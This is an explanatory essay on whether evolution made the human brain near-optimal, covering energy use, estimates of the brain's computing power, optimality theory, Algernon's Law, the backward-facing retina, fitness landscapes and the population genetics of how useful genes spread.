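# Is the human brain near-optimal? What evolution's long search says about the limits of intelligence

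## What it would mean for the brain's design to be near-optimal

The human brain is a product of more than half a billion years of natural selection on nervous systems. Some neuroscientists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that its design must therefore be close to the best possible, so machines that think as well will be hard to build or will soon reach a limit of their own. Others answer that selection tried very few of the possible designs and worked under restrictions that engineers don't face, since every brain had to grow from a single cell, run on food and help its owner leave descendants.

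Douglas Fox presented the first view in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), suggesting that life may have "arrived at an optimal neural blueprint". Ma and Guo give a more recent version in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026), calculating that the brain has reached 79% of a physical limit on energy efficiency. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes the opposing view, calling human intelligence "merely one variant" and listing the advantages of silicon over neurons: signals near the speed of light (compared with 120 metres per second in nerves), storage that does not fade, and skills that one machine can copy to another.

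### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branches, called dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon carries its own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, protein pores called ion channels open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, its contact points with other cells, where the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think these changes store much of memory.

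*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses round figures of 10^11 neurons, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. Most papers quote 86 billion neurons. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced that number to four male brains, which support an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found, on five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made that lower count, still defends the usual number and answers the criticism of small samples in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). This disagreement hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because the other quantities are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

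Power use is better known. The usual figure is about 20 watts, though Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the most detailed case for an efficient brain written with AI in mind, uses 10. Oxygen consumption favours the higher figure. According to the review *Synapses* (2022), an adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, 2% of body weight, and consumes about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, about 20% of the body's total at rest. Burning glucose releases roughly 21 kilojoules per litre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts.

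Whether the brain looks near-optimal can depend on which power figure is used. Ma and Guo get their 79% by dividing a theoretical minimum of 2.37 watts by 3 watts, their figure for computing and communication alone. Dividing the same minimum by the brain's full 20 watts gives 12%. The minimum comes from their model of neural activity, and they call it "merely a rough reference".

### Optimal by which measure?

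"Near-optimal" has a meaning only when someone has named a measure and a set of constraints. A design is near-optimal if it comes close to the best value of that measure that the constraints allow. *Brain Efficiency* separates six measures:

- **Energy per operation**, or how many operations a joule buys. Ma and Guo's claim concerns this one.
- **Volume**, or operations per cubic millimetre. Cannell thinks the brain is perhaps 10 to 100 times wider than physics strictly requires, partly because a smaller brain with the same output of heat would be very hard to cool.
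- **Speed**, meaning the delay before an answer. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock.
- **Circuit size**, the number of parts and steps that a basic task takes.
- **Data efficiency**, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.
- **Quality of the learned algorithms**, or how well the procedures that a brain has acquired suit the tasks that matter.

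The last item is probably nearest to what most people mean by intelligence, and Cannell's essay names it only to set it aside.

The brain is clearly far slower than the best possible design. Cannell argues that it is slow because its energy budget is small: a machine equivalent to the brain that draws 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would draw about 10 megawatts at a billion. So the brain might be near-optimal in speed for 10 watts. But this argument assumes that the brain is already near the limit of energy efficiency. If it isn't, a faster brain could run on the same budget.

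Widening an axon makes its pulses faster, but the axon also uses more energy and takes up more space. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its pulses by only about 40%. This is consistent with speed growing with the square root of width. If the axon's length stays the same, doubling its width also quadruples its volume.

| Width | Speed | Energy | Volume |
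| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The thin axon uses less energy and takes up less space than the thick one, but it carries signals more slowly. Physics alone doesn't determine which is better, because that depends on how much a late signal harms the animal.

A whole brain faces many such conflicts. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) reviews features of the cerebral cortex that stay nearly constant from mouse to human, such as the density and average size of synapses. It argues that the cortex is a set of compromises, because improving one quantity often worsens another. When neuroscientists call a mechanism optimal, they usually mean that it makes the best trade between performance and resources, according to *Efficient Mechanisms* (Fuentes, 2023). Such a design is called Pareto-optimal,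 which means that nobody can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. Every row of the table meets that standard, and a brain could meet it too while still being far from the best possible on any given measure.

Near-optimality can be defined exactly for a small enough piece of brain, though nobody can yet specify the task precisely enough to do this for the whole brain. In *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, Remme, Rinzel and Schreiber (2018) modelled cells in the auditory brainstem that detect when two signals arrive together. The trade-off between performing this task well and saving energy predicted ranges for the cells' shape and membrane properties. The task constrained the cells more strongly than energy use did.

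### Best among which designs?

Whether a design is optimal depends on the constraints as well as the measure. A local optimum is a design that every small change makes worse, although a larger change might make it better. The global optimum is the best design the constraints allow.

Ion channels, for example, are unreliable because heat alone can flip them open or shut. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin compares the channel to a valve on a spring. Noise flips the valve less often if the spring is stiffer, but each switch then uses more of the cell's energy. If selection has produced the best stiffness, any small change would make the channel worse overall, so the channel is at a local optimum. A different kind of switch might still work better, but selection may have no path to it because it has to build on parts that already work.

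A second distinction is between the best possible brain made of neurons and the best possible one made of any material. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to signal reliably at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because so few channels remain that one accidental opening can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the cortex are close to that size. This is good evidence of a limit, but only for fibres that signal through ion channels, which metal wires don't have. Chips also have noise problems, but at smaller sizes than axons do. Transistors already measured 22 nanometres in 2011, when Fox's article *The limits of intelligence* appeared. The same objection came up in a LessWrong discussion of the article, that Fox was describing how clever an organism could have evolved to be, which leaves out machines made of other materials.

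Whether the brain is near-optimal also depends on the goal. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and thinking matters only as far as it helps with that. Sterling and Laughlin (2015), in *Principles of Neural Design*, take the core task of every brain to be regulating the body, above all by anticipating its needs. They admire small animals for computing only what they must, which avoids wasting resources. Judged by descendants, a human brain could be superb and still be mediocre at proving theorems, since that skill brought our ancestors few if any extra children.

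### How much computing does the brain do?

Comparing brains with machines takes a common unit. The usual one is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, with FLOP/s for the number done each second. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can. "Task" here means turning given inputs into the right outputs, for instance reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The report uses four methods:

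- The mechanistic method adds up what a model of the brain's signalling and learning would need: 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already roughly do, such as the retina or a piece of the visual cortex, and scales the software's cost up to the whole brain.
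- The limit method combines the 20-watt budget with the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release, and arrives at a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for an ideal machine doing standard arithmetic.
- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain can move around to how much computing would be worth doing there; Carlsmith describes it without vetting its estimates.

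Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method and concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics processor could perform ten times the bottom of that range, and Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform four times the top. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the mechanistic method and adjusts its estimate modestly downward. Ma and Guo reach 6.24 × 10^18, some sixty times the top of Carlsmith's range, though they concede that their model is not well suited to counting in FLOP.

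None of these numbers measures how efficient the brain is. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying the only bridge in town, which can teach someone that 100,000 bricks are enough to build another like it, but not how few would be enough. The mechanistic estimate would be the same even if a better algorithm could do the brain's work with a thousandth of the operations. Enough hardware is also not sufficient for a working mind, because someone has to find the software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it. Forecasters have still relied heavily on the estimate as a biological anchor, a quantity from biology that helps them guess how much computation human-level AI needs.

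### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the case for a near-optimal brain that machines will struggle to match runs as follows.

1. **Selection has searched long and hard.** Nobody disputes the half a billion years. The evidence to weigh is how many animals lived and bred in that time, how many variants they carried, and how that total compares with the number of possible genomes.

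2. **Long, hard searches find efficient designs.** Sterling and Laughlin expect "nothing superfluous" in a large brain, because each mechanism has to pay for itself. Fox adds an argument from convergence, which he takes from the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth: the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. That is some evidence that selection finds the same good answer repeatedly. But all of these animals build with neurons, so the agreement could equally mark the best that neurons can do, or a shared local optimum. Known cases where a simple change would improve an evolved design, and the reasons why selection has not made it, bear on this step directly.

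3. **So the brain is near a limit.** Here measurement can take over from reasoning about history. The relevant results are the brain's energy use set against physical minimums, its wiring set against calculated layouts, and its rate of learning set against that of artificial networks. Differences between species and between people count too, because large differences in ability between similar brains would suggest that most of them have room to improve. Laughlin, whose work supplies some of the best evidence for physical limits, doubts that there is a hard ceiling on brain function and expects diminishing returns instead.

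4. **So machines will struggle to match or pass it.** The evidence lies in how engineered devices compare with evolved ones at the same job, and in how machine intelligence has in fact progressed. Even *Brain Efficiency* stops short of this conclusion. Cannell argues that if brains are efficient, human-level AI arrives only when conventional chips are close to their own limits, and the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is slow. That is a claim about timing, and it leaves room for machines that pass the brain.

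The argument is valid only if "efficient" means the same thing throughout, and in most versions it does not. Step 2 measures efficiency by reproductive success in animals made of cells. Step 3 usually measures it by energy per operation, and step 4 is about the quality of thought in machines made of any material and using any amount of power. Each change needs its own evidence. The last is the largest because machines are not limited to the brain's 20 watts. A machine that draws 20 kilowatts can do the same work as the brain while being a thousand times less efficient.

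## Why evolved designs might be hard to improve, and the known exceptions

Natural selection can reach a good design in small steps, because a mutation that helps a little spreads and later mutations build on it. The biologist Richard Dawkins showed how much difference this makes in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), with a computer program that searched for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. A random string has about a 1 in 10^40 chance of matching the line. Dawkins' program started with a random string, copied it with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and repeated the process. It reached the line in 43 generations. The program had an advantage over nature because every correct letter counted immediately, so some small change always helped. How often that is true of real organisms is a large part of the disagreement about evolved design.

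Selection also acts on whole animals. An engineer can test a new part on a bench, but a mutation that alters a neuron has to work in an animal that is also growing, going hungry, fighting infections and looking for a mate, so hidden side effects count against it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) points out that people who intervene in the body have a much poorer record than evolution. Even medicine, which mostly tries to repair the body rather than improve it, has promoted drugs and diets, sometimes based on large clinical trials, that later turned out to be harmful.

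Waste is also harmful, especially in the brain, which uses a fifth of an adult's energy and 60% of a newborn's. An adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, so a mutation that cut its energy use by 1% with no loss of function would save about 4 kilocalories a day, the energy in a gram of sugar. That's tiny, but every descendant who inherited the mutation would also save energy every day. Selection has probably already produced most of the easy savings.

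This is a reason to expect an economical brain more than a clever one. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* describes several experiments that measured the drawbacks of extra brainpower. Bigger-brained male guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Learning may reduce fertility in cabbage white butterflies, and it was associated with shorter lives in bumblebees. Guppies can therefore grow larger brains than they ordinarily do, and the ordinary size is probably closer to the point beyond which a larger brain means fewer offspring.

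### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg applied this reasoning to human enhancement, which they define as improving some function of the body beyond its normal healthy range or adding a new one. If a proposed change would be an improvement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to an extremely skilled engineer, though they know it isn't one, because the ways the comparison fails show where less skilled human engineers might do better.

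*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), a revised version by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, sorts the possible answers into altered tradeoffs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

An altered tradeoff is one that was good for our ancestors but isn't good now. For example, a larger or busier brain needs more food, which was often scarce. A larger head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Babies could have done more of their growing after birth, but a longer childhood was dangerous. Today, food is plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. A treatment that modestly increased brain growth before birth, or prolonged it in infancy, might therefore be worth having now, even though selection would have removed a mutation with the same effect.

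Bostrom and colleagues are more wary of stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil, which keep people awake. If sleep only saved energy, sleeping less would be worthwhile for anyone with enough to eat, but sleep has other functions that researchers understand poorly. Nobody can therefore say what the original evolutionary trade-off was.

Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that selection could not reach, or had not reached yet. Some were never possible. No organism is likely to grow a silicon chip, and although bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, they cannot join them into a continuous piece, which explains why nobody has metal nerves. The lack of metal would not matter if evolution had reached the same effect by other means. It did find other ways to speed up nerve signals, such as wider axons and a fatty insulation called myelin, but even with both, nerves are far slower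 than metal wires.

Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum. Bostrom and colleagues give the appendix as a likely example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection can't remove it gradually. Genes with several effects can cause a similar problem. The ε4 variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E, a protein that carries fats, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it also protects children from diarrhoea and may help early brain development. Ideally, people would have the variant in childhood and lose its effects later. Other genes might eventually evolve to counteract the harm, but that can take a very long time.

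Inheritance can also keep a population from reaching the best arrangement. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. Where malaria is common, a population would do best if everyone had exactly one copy. But when two people with one copy each have a child, the child has a 25% chance of inheriting two.

Even when nothing stands in the way, selection can be late. Bostrom and colleagues give 9,200 generations as the time for a gene that raises fitness by 0.1% to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. (They describe the gene as recessive, but the figure fits one that helps even in a single copy. A recessive gene would take about ten million generations, because while it is rare almost nobody inherits two.)

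Value discordance means that people want something other than what selection favours. Contraception is the simplest example, because selection for leaving descendants would not produce an easy way to avoid having them. Mathematical ability is an example that involves the brain, since people can value a proof whether or not it helps anyone have children. It fits equally well as an altered tradeoff, which is mainly how Bostrom and colleagues discuss it, because modern life rewards mathematics more than hunting and gathering did. They think fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematical ability, since there has been little selection for it as such, only for general learning abilities that people can also use for mathematics. The improvement might require some of the cortex that now handles smell or navigation.

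That gap between fitness and intelligence is a serious problem for the argument that the brain is near-optimal. The level of intelligence that humans reached is roughly the point beyond which further gains would have done a hunter-gatherer more harm than good. It is very weak evidence of how much more intelligence was possible.

Someone who defends a memory pill by appealing to values other than fitness still has to explain how the pill would have reduced fitness, and judge whether that harm is acceptable. For example, geneticists have bred "Doogie" mice with better memories, but the mice were also more sensitive to pain. If nobody can think of a drawback, Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a warning, because there may be one that nobody has noticed.

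### Do biologists assume too much good design?

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many fellow biologists of seeing good design everywhere. A spandrel is the tapering space left over where a dome rests on arches. Any dome on arches has such spaces, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect built the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are also by-products. Others may come from genetic drift (random change in gene frequencies) or from the way embryos develop.

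They objected to biologists' methods as much as to their claims about nature. A biologist would divide an animal into traits and invent a use for each. If the use turned out to be wrong, the biologist would invent another. If a trait looked imperfect, the biologist could always call it the best compromise between competing demands. Since no observation could count against good design, none really supported it.

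Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to this kind of criticism in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). They explained that a modeller lists the designs or behaviours the animal could have had, chooses a quantity to maximise (often a stand-in for fitness, such as food gathered per hour), and states how the options trade off against each other. The modeller then compares the model's best option with the real animal. If they differ, at least one assumption about the options, the quantity or the tradeoffs is wrong. Modellers assume that selection has been at work and use the comparison to test their understanding of the constraints.

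This is a good defence of the models, but it also limits what they can show about brains. If an axon has the width a model predicts, the match is evidence that the modeller identified the right pressures and constraints. It isn't evidence that the design is the best possible, because the model only compares different widths of axon and leaves out alternatives such as copper wires.

In other cases, the best option depends on what everyone else does. Maynard Smith's work on these cases led to the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can displace once everyone has adopted it. Such a strategy can be bad for the species. Peacocks would probably do better as a species with shorter tails, but a single short-tailed peacock would find no mate.

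Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan (2011) applied Gould and Lewontin's criticism to the optimality challenge. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they are looking for the ways in which evolution is *not* optimal. If they overestimate evolution, they say, the only result is more false alarms, and an enhancement that still passes the test is all the more likely to be safe. That is a fair answer for a safety check on changes to human bodies, but it doesn't help someone who uses the challenge to argue that machines can't beat the brain, because there overestimating evolution leads directly to the wrong conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues themselves say that expecting to beat evolution becomes more reasonable as technology advances.

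### The backward-facing retina

The best-known dispute over a particular design concerns the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. It is relevant here because it develops from the embryo's brain. In every vertebrate, the retina appears to be backwards. Its photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, point away from the light, which has to cross several layers of nerve cells to reach them. The axons that carry the signal to the brain run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, creating a blind spot. Octopuses also have camera-like eyes, but their photoreceptors point towards the light and their axons leave from behind, so they have no blind spot.

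Dawkins remarked in *The Blind Watchmaker* that any engineer would have pointed the photocells at the light. The usual explanation for why vertebrate photoreceptors point away from it is historical. The eye begins as a bulge of the hollow tube that becomes the brain, and the bulge folds into a cup, which leaves the photoreceptors on the far side. Turning them round would take many coordinated changes to the embryo, and a retina halfway there would probably be worse than either version, which would make the layout a local optimum.

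Defenders of the layout start from how much support photoreceptors need. They use a great deal of energy and constantly replace their light-sensitive tips. Directly behind them is a dark layer of cells that digests the old tips and recycles the pigment, and behind that is a rich supply of blood. If human photoreceptors pointed the other way, this machinery would have to stand in the light's path or work from further off. (Octopuses can manage without it partly because their pigment recovers in a different way.)

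The layers in front also do less harm than one might think. At the fovea, the spot people use for reading, they are pushed aside. Elsewhere, long, thin cells called Müller cells run through the retina. In *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (2007), Kristian Franze and colleagues found that these cells conduct light much as glass fibres do. Amichai Labin and colleagues (2014) found that in guinea pigs they concentrate green and red light on the cones, which serve colour vision, while more of the blue reaches the rods, which work in dim light. Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier (2009) add that the layout saves space, which matters most for small animals, because the nerve cells occupy room inside the eye that would otherwise be empty.

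These findings make the retina look much better than its critics thought, but they don't show that its design is the best possible. Most of them show how well selection has refined a retina that already faced backwards. An equally refined forward-facing retina might be better still, but no vertebrate has one, so nobody can make the comparison. The blind spot is still a drawback, although a small one for an animal whose eyes each see what falls in the other's blind spot.

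Most early digital camera sensors had the same problem, because their metal wiring lay in front of the light-detecting layer and blocked some of the light. Manufacturers later flipped the design to put the wiring behind that layer, and the new sensors caught more light. They could make this change directly, without needing a series of intermediate designs that each sold better than the last.

The brain may well be like the retina, with parts that selection has finely tuned in a layout that is partly an accident of history. If so, we can't tell from measurements of excellent parts whether the whole brain could be much better.

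### The Algernon argument

Twelve years before Bostrom and Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) applied similar reasoning to intelligence alone in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines.

The human brain grew a great deal in a short time, so much of its machinery for thinking is recent. Other parts have had little time to come to depend on it, so new mutations should still be able to change it. If one simple mutation could make people far more intelligent without reducing how many offspring they have, it would probably have appeared and spread by now. On this argument, any simple mutation that could still make people far more intelligent should reduce the number of offspring they have overall.

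Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, describes three possible drawbacks of a change that increases intelligence. Geniuses might lose interest in having children, or their neighbours might lynch them. The change might run into a biological limit, such as hip width or energy supply. Or it might improve one mental ability by taking neurons from another, which Yudkowsky considers the main problem.

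Yudkowsky illustrates that last drawback with a hypothetical ability that looks ahead through a tree of possibilities, with four options at each step. Looking ten steps ahead means covering 4^10 possibilities, or about a million, and Yudkowsky allows one neuron for each. If this ability took over all of another ability's million neurons, the other ability would be lost, and the first could look only half a step further, a 5% improvement, because 4^10.5 is twice 4^10. The result depends heavily on the assumption that thinking is an exhaustive search. A brain that learned which options to ignore could gain much more from the same neurons. Yudkowsky offers the example only for the sake of discussion.

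Yudkowsky lists many exceptions to the law. Extra neurons might help, since the birth canal no longer has to limit the size of an adult's brain. A drug that doubled the speed of neurons but multiplied their energy use by eight might also help, because modern people could eat more. Removing boredom might let people work longer on problems that do nothing for their genes. Engineers could also combine several changes that are each harmful alone and helpful only together, which evolution would take a very long time to assemble. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who used the argument to explain why so few "smart drugs" do much, finds an exception in each of the law's qualifying words. An enhancement may be complicated instead of simple, small instead of major, or good for the person but bad for reproduction.

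Others have objected that the law itself is too strong. The programmer Hal Finney doubted that evolution had already found every simple gain. Humans began to pull away from other apes in intelligence about a million years ago, which Finney (2002) estimated at perhaps 50,000 generations. Bacteria that divide once an hour go through that many in about six years. This objection is strong because the whole argument depends on the search having been thorough. By 2002, Yudkowsky had already softened the wording to say that a simple enhancement was only "probably" a disadvantage.

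JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, cites iodine and coffee as simple things that improve thinking. Neither is a strong counterexample to the law. Iodine is a chemical element, so no mutation could enable the body to make it, and a supplement mainly helps people whose diet contains too little. Coffee makes people more alert partly by holding off sleep, with the unknown downsides that Bostrom and colleagues worry about. So the law still seems a sensible guide to pills and single mutations.

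This argument applies much less to machines, which aren't simple changes to a human brain. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a computer already running at capacity. Doubling the wattage won't make it faster, so anyone who wants more from it has to add real resources and explain why evolution hadn't already added them. For a machine this is easy to explain, because evolution could not have added a power station or a warehouse full of processors.

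### When a long search is evidence of good design

Evolution's long search is evidence that a feature of the brain is near-optimal only if the feature affected reproduction over many generations, in conditions similar to those that matter now. Better designs must also have been reachable through a series of small steps, using materials that cells can make, with no step so harmful that it would have died out. And there must have been enough animals and enough time for the right mutations to appear and spread.

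The energy cost of a nerve signal meets these conditions fairly well. Food has been limited for most animals with neurons, and the width of an axon or the number of its ion channels can change by small amounts, so selection probably hasn't left large, easy savings there. The case is weaker for the brain's overall layout, because a layout that appears early, like the retina's, is hard to change once other parts have evolved around it. The case is weaker still for abstract reasoning, because selection hardly acted on much of what people now use it for, such as writing proofs and software.

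## How much of the space of possible brains evolution could have searched

The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated, very roughly, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes this figure as one way to gauge the power of evolution's search. The space evolution had to search is far larger. A human genome is about 3 billion letters long, and each letter can be any of four, so there are 4^(3 billion), or about 10^(1.8 billion), possible genomes of that length.

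Most of those creatures had no brain. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, but only about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans. If 10^19 small animals with brains had been alive throughout the past half a billion years, breeding twice a year, the total would be 10^28. Far fewer were human ancestors. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, puts the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens* at about 10,000 and the period of rapid brain growth at about two million years. That is 80,000 generations of 25 years, or fewer than a billion parents if the population stayed near 10,000.

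The space is also smaller than it looks, because much of the genome makes no detectable difference to survival. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. But 15% of the letters still allow about 10^(270 million) combinations, far more than evolution could have searched.

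Trying only a tiny fraction of the possible brains doesn't rule out finding one close to the best, and artificial neural networks show why. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to reduce the program's errors. A small network with a million weights of 16 bits each has about 10^(4.8 million) possible settings. A training run of a million steps visits only a million of them, yet it often produces a network that does its job well. Baum used the estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 to argue that evolution could not have relied on brute force.

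The success of training shows only that a search can succeed after visiting almost none of the possibilities. It doesn't show that evolution searched well, because evolution searches differently. At each step, the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, then changes all the weights at once. Mutations are random with respect to what the animal needs, and an animal tests all of its mutations together in a single life.

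### The shape of the landscape

Biologists picture the possible genomes as a fitness landscape, in which nearby points are similar genomes and height is reproductive success. Selection can easily climb a single smooth hill, however large the landscape is, but finding a good design on an isolated spike is almost impossible. The search also depends on which variations mutations can produce. Shulman and Bostrom mention Baum's view that the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable product of early evolution because it affects those variations. For example, a mutation that lengthens every finger is more likely to be useful than one that lengthens a random bone.

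Our existence doesn't show that the fitness landscape was easy for evolution to search. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that there is no smooth path to human-level intelligence, and that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Better evidence has to come from sources such as independent origins of intelligence in other animals or direct measurements of fitness landscapes.

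Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* describes how selection may never reach the top of any hill in a fitness landscape. This problem arises when genes interact, so that a mutation is helpful alongside one version of another gene and harmful alongside a different version. The more usual worry is that selection gets stuck on a low hill.

Kaznatcheev's thesis, *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (2020), gives an example with six genes, each with two versions, written 0 and 1. The population starts at 000000 and the only fitness peak is at 000011, so two changes would be enough, and both would raise fitness. But if the fittest available mutation always spreads, the population takes 14 steps to reach the peak, each of which raises fitness. With 2n genes the route has 2^(n+1) − 2 steps, so every two extra genes roughly double its length. With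 120 genes and one step every second, reaching the peak would take about five times the age of the universe.

Kaznatcheev also describes landscapes where every uphill route from some starting points is exponentially long, so a better choice of steps wouldn't help. In a related result, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that the time a population needs to find a sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the sequence's length on many landscapes, even where broad slopes lead towards the target.

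These are mathematical results about what can happen, and Kaznatcheev doesn't claim that such landscapes are common in nature. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) calls the subject underexplored. Kaznatcheev discusses some measurements of short genes in yeast. One group tested 981 of the 999 possible single-letter changes to a 333-letter gene and found none better than the original, so that gene seems to be at a peak. Another group tested 207 of the 216 possible changes to a 72-letter gene and found two that were clearly better. That gene might be on a hard landscape, or it might be well suited to wild conditions and slightly less suited to the laboratory.

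If the brain evolved on a hard landscape, it isn't even at a local optimum, because small improvements are still available. Evolution could nevertheless have improved it a great deal already. Bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment have kept getting fitter by ever smaller amounts, which is the pattern Kaznatcheev expects on hard landscapes.

### How long a useful gene takes to appear and spread

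Suppose that a version of a gene makes up a fraction p of all copies in a population, and that each copy raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s. The odds of picking that version at random are p/(1 − p). Every generation multiplies those odds by 1 + s. After t generations, the odds have grown by a factor of (1 + s)^t, which is close to e^(st) when s is small. Setting this equal to the ratio of the final odds to the starting odds, and solving for t, gives

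t ≈ (1/s) ln[p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1))]

where p0 is the starting fraction and p1 the final one. For an advantage of 0.1% and a rise from 0.01% to 50%, the odds grow from 1/9,999 to 1. The logarithm of 9,999 is 9.21, so the spread takes about 9,200 generations. This is the figure that Bostrom and colleagues give.

A recessive gene helps only when an individual has two copies, so its odds grow by a factor of about 1 + sp per generation instead of 1 + s. At p = 0.01%, it therefore spreads 10,000 times more slowly at first. The term 1/(s × p0) accounts for most of the resulting wait of ten million generations.

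Both calculations start with a gene that is already present in many copies, but it first has to appear. A child has about 70 letters in its genome that neither parent had, so 10,000 births produce about 700,000 new mutations. A human genome has 9 billion possible single-letter changes, three for each letter. In a population of 10,000, any particular change therefore appears about once in 13,000 generations, or roughly every 320,000 years.

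Helpful mutations then usually disappear by chance, because their first few carriers die young or have no children. A standard result in population genetics is that a new mutation's chance of surviving this is about twice its advantage, or 1 in 500 for an advantage of 0.1%. It would therefore take 6.5 million generations, or about 160 million years, for a particular letter change with that advantage to arise and take hold. With an advantage of 10%, it would take about 1.6 million years.

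This helps show how far the Algernon argument applies. If one particular letter change would have given our ancestors a 10% advantage, there's a good chance they would have acquired it during the two million years of rapid brain growth. They would probably have missed a change that gave a 0.1% advantage. But thousands of different letters affect a trait such as brain size, and selection can alter the trait by changing only some of them. The wait for a particular change is also shorter in larger populations. It would be a thousand times shorter among ten million animals with the same mutation rate, so the argument is stronger for parts of the brain that we inherited from small, numerous ancestors.

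Even close to the genome our ancestors already had, selection tested most single-letter changes but very few pairs of them. There are about 4 × 10^19 possible pairs. In 80,000 generations of 10,000 births, about 2 × 10^12 pairs would have arisen as new mutations in the same child, or one in every 20 million possible pairs. Harmless mutations can persist in a population until they are combined with others, which raises the number, but only to a very small share of the total.

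### Drift

Genetic drift happens because some animals have more offspring through luck, which makes their genes more common whatever those genes do. It is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads usually strays further from half in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. Biologists measure drift by the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

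Selection on a single gene overcomes genetic drift only if the gene's advantage is greater than about 1 divided by the effective population size. *Diversity and metabolic energy in bacteria* takes this threshold from the geneticist Michael Lynch. With an effective population of 10,000, a common figure for our ancestors, the threshold is about 0.01%.

The brain's energy use illustrates how small that is. Someone who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day spends about 400 of them on the brain. Suppose that saving 1% of the body's energy raised fitness by 1%, which is only a guess. A mutation would have to save more than 0.2 kilocalories a day, or about 0.05% of the brain's consumption, for selection to favour it reliably. Drift could therefore have outweighed selection for very small savings, but not for large ones.

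Lynch developed this reasoning into the drift-barrier hypothesis. As selection improves a trait, the remaining improvements usually get smaller, until their benefit falls below the threshold and progress stops. The trait ends up good but imperfect, and worse in species with small populations.

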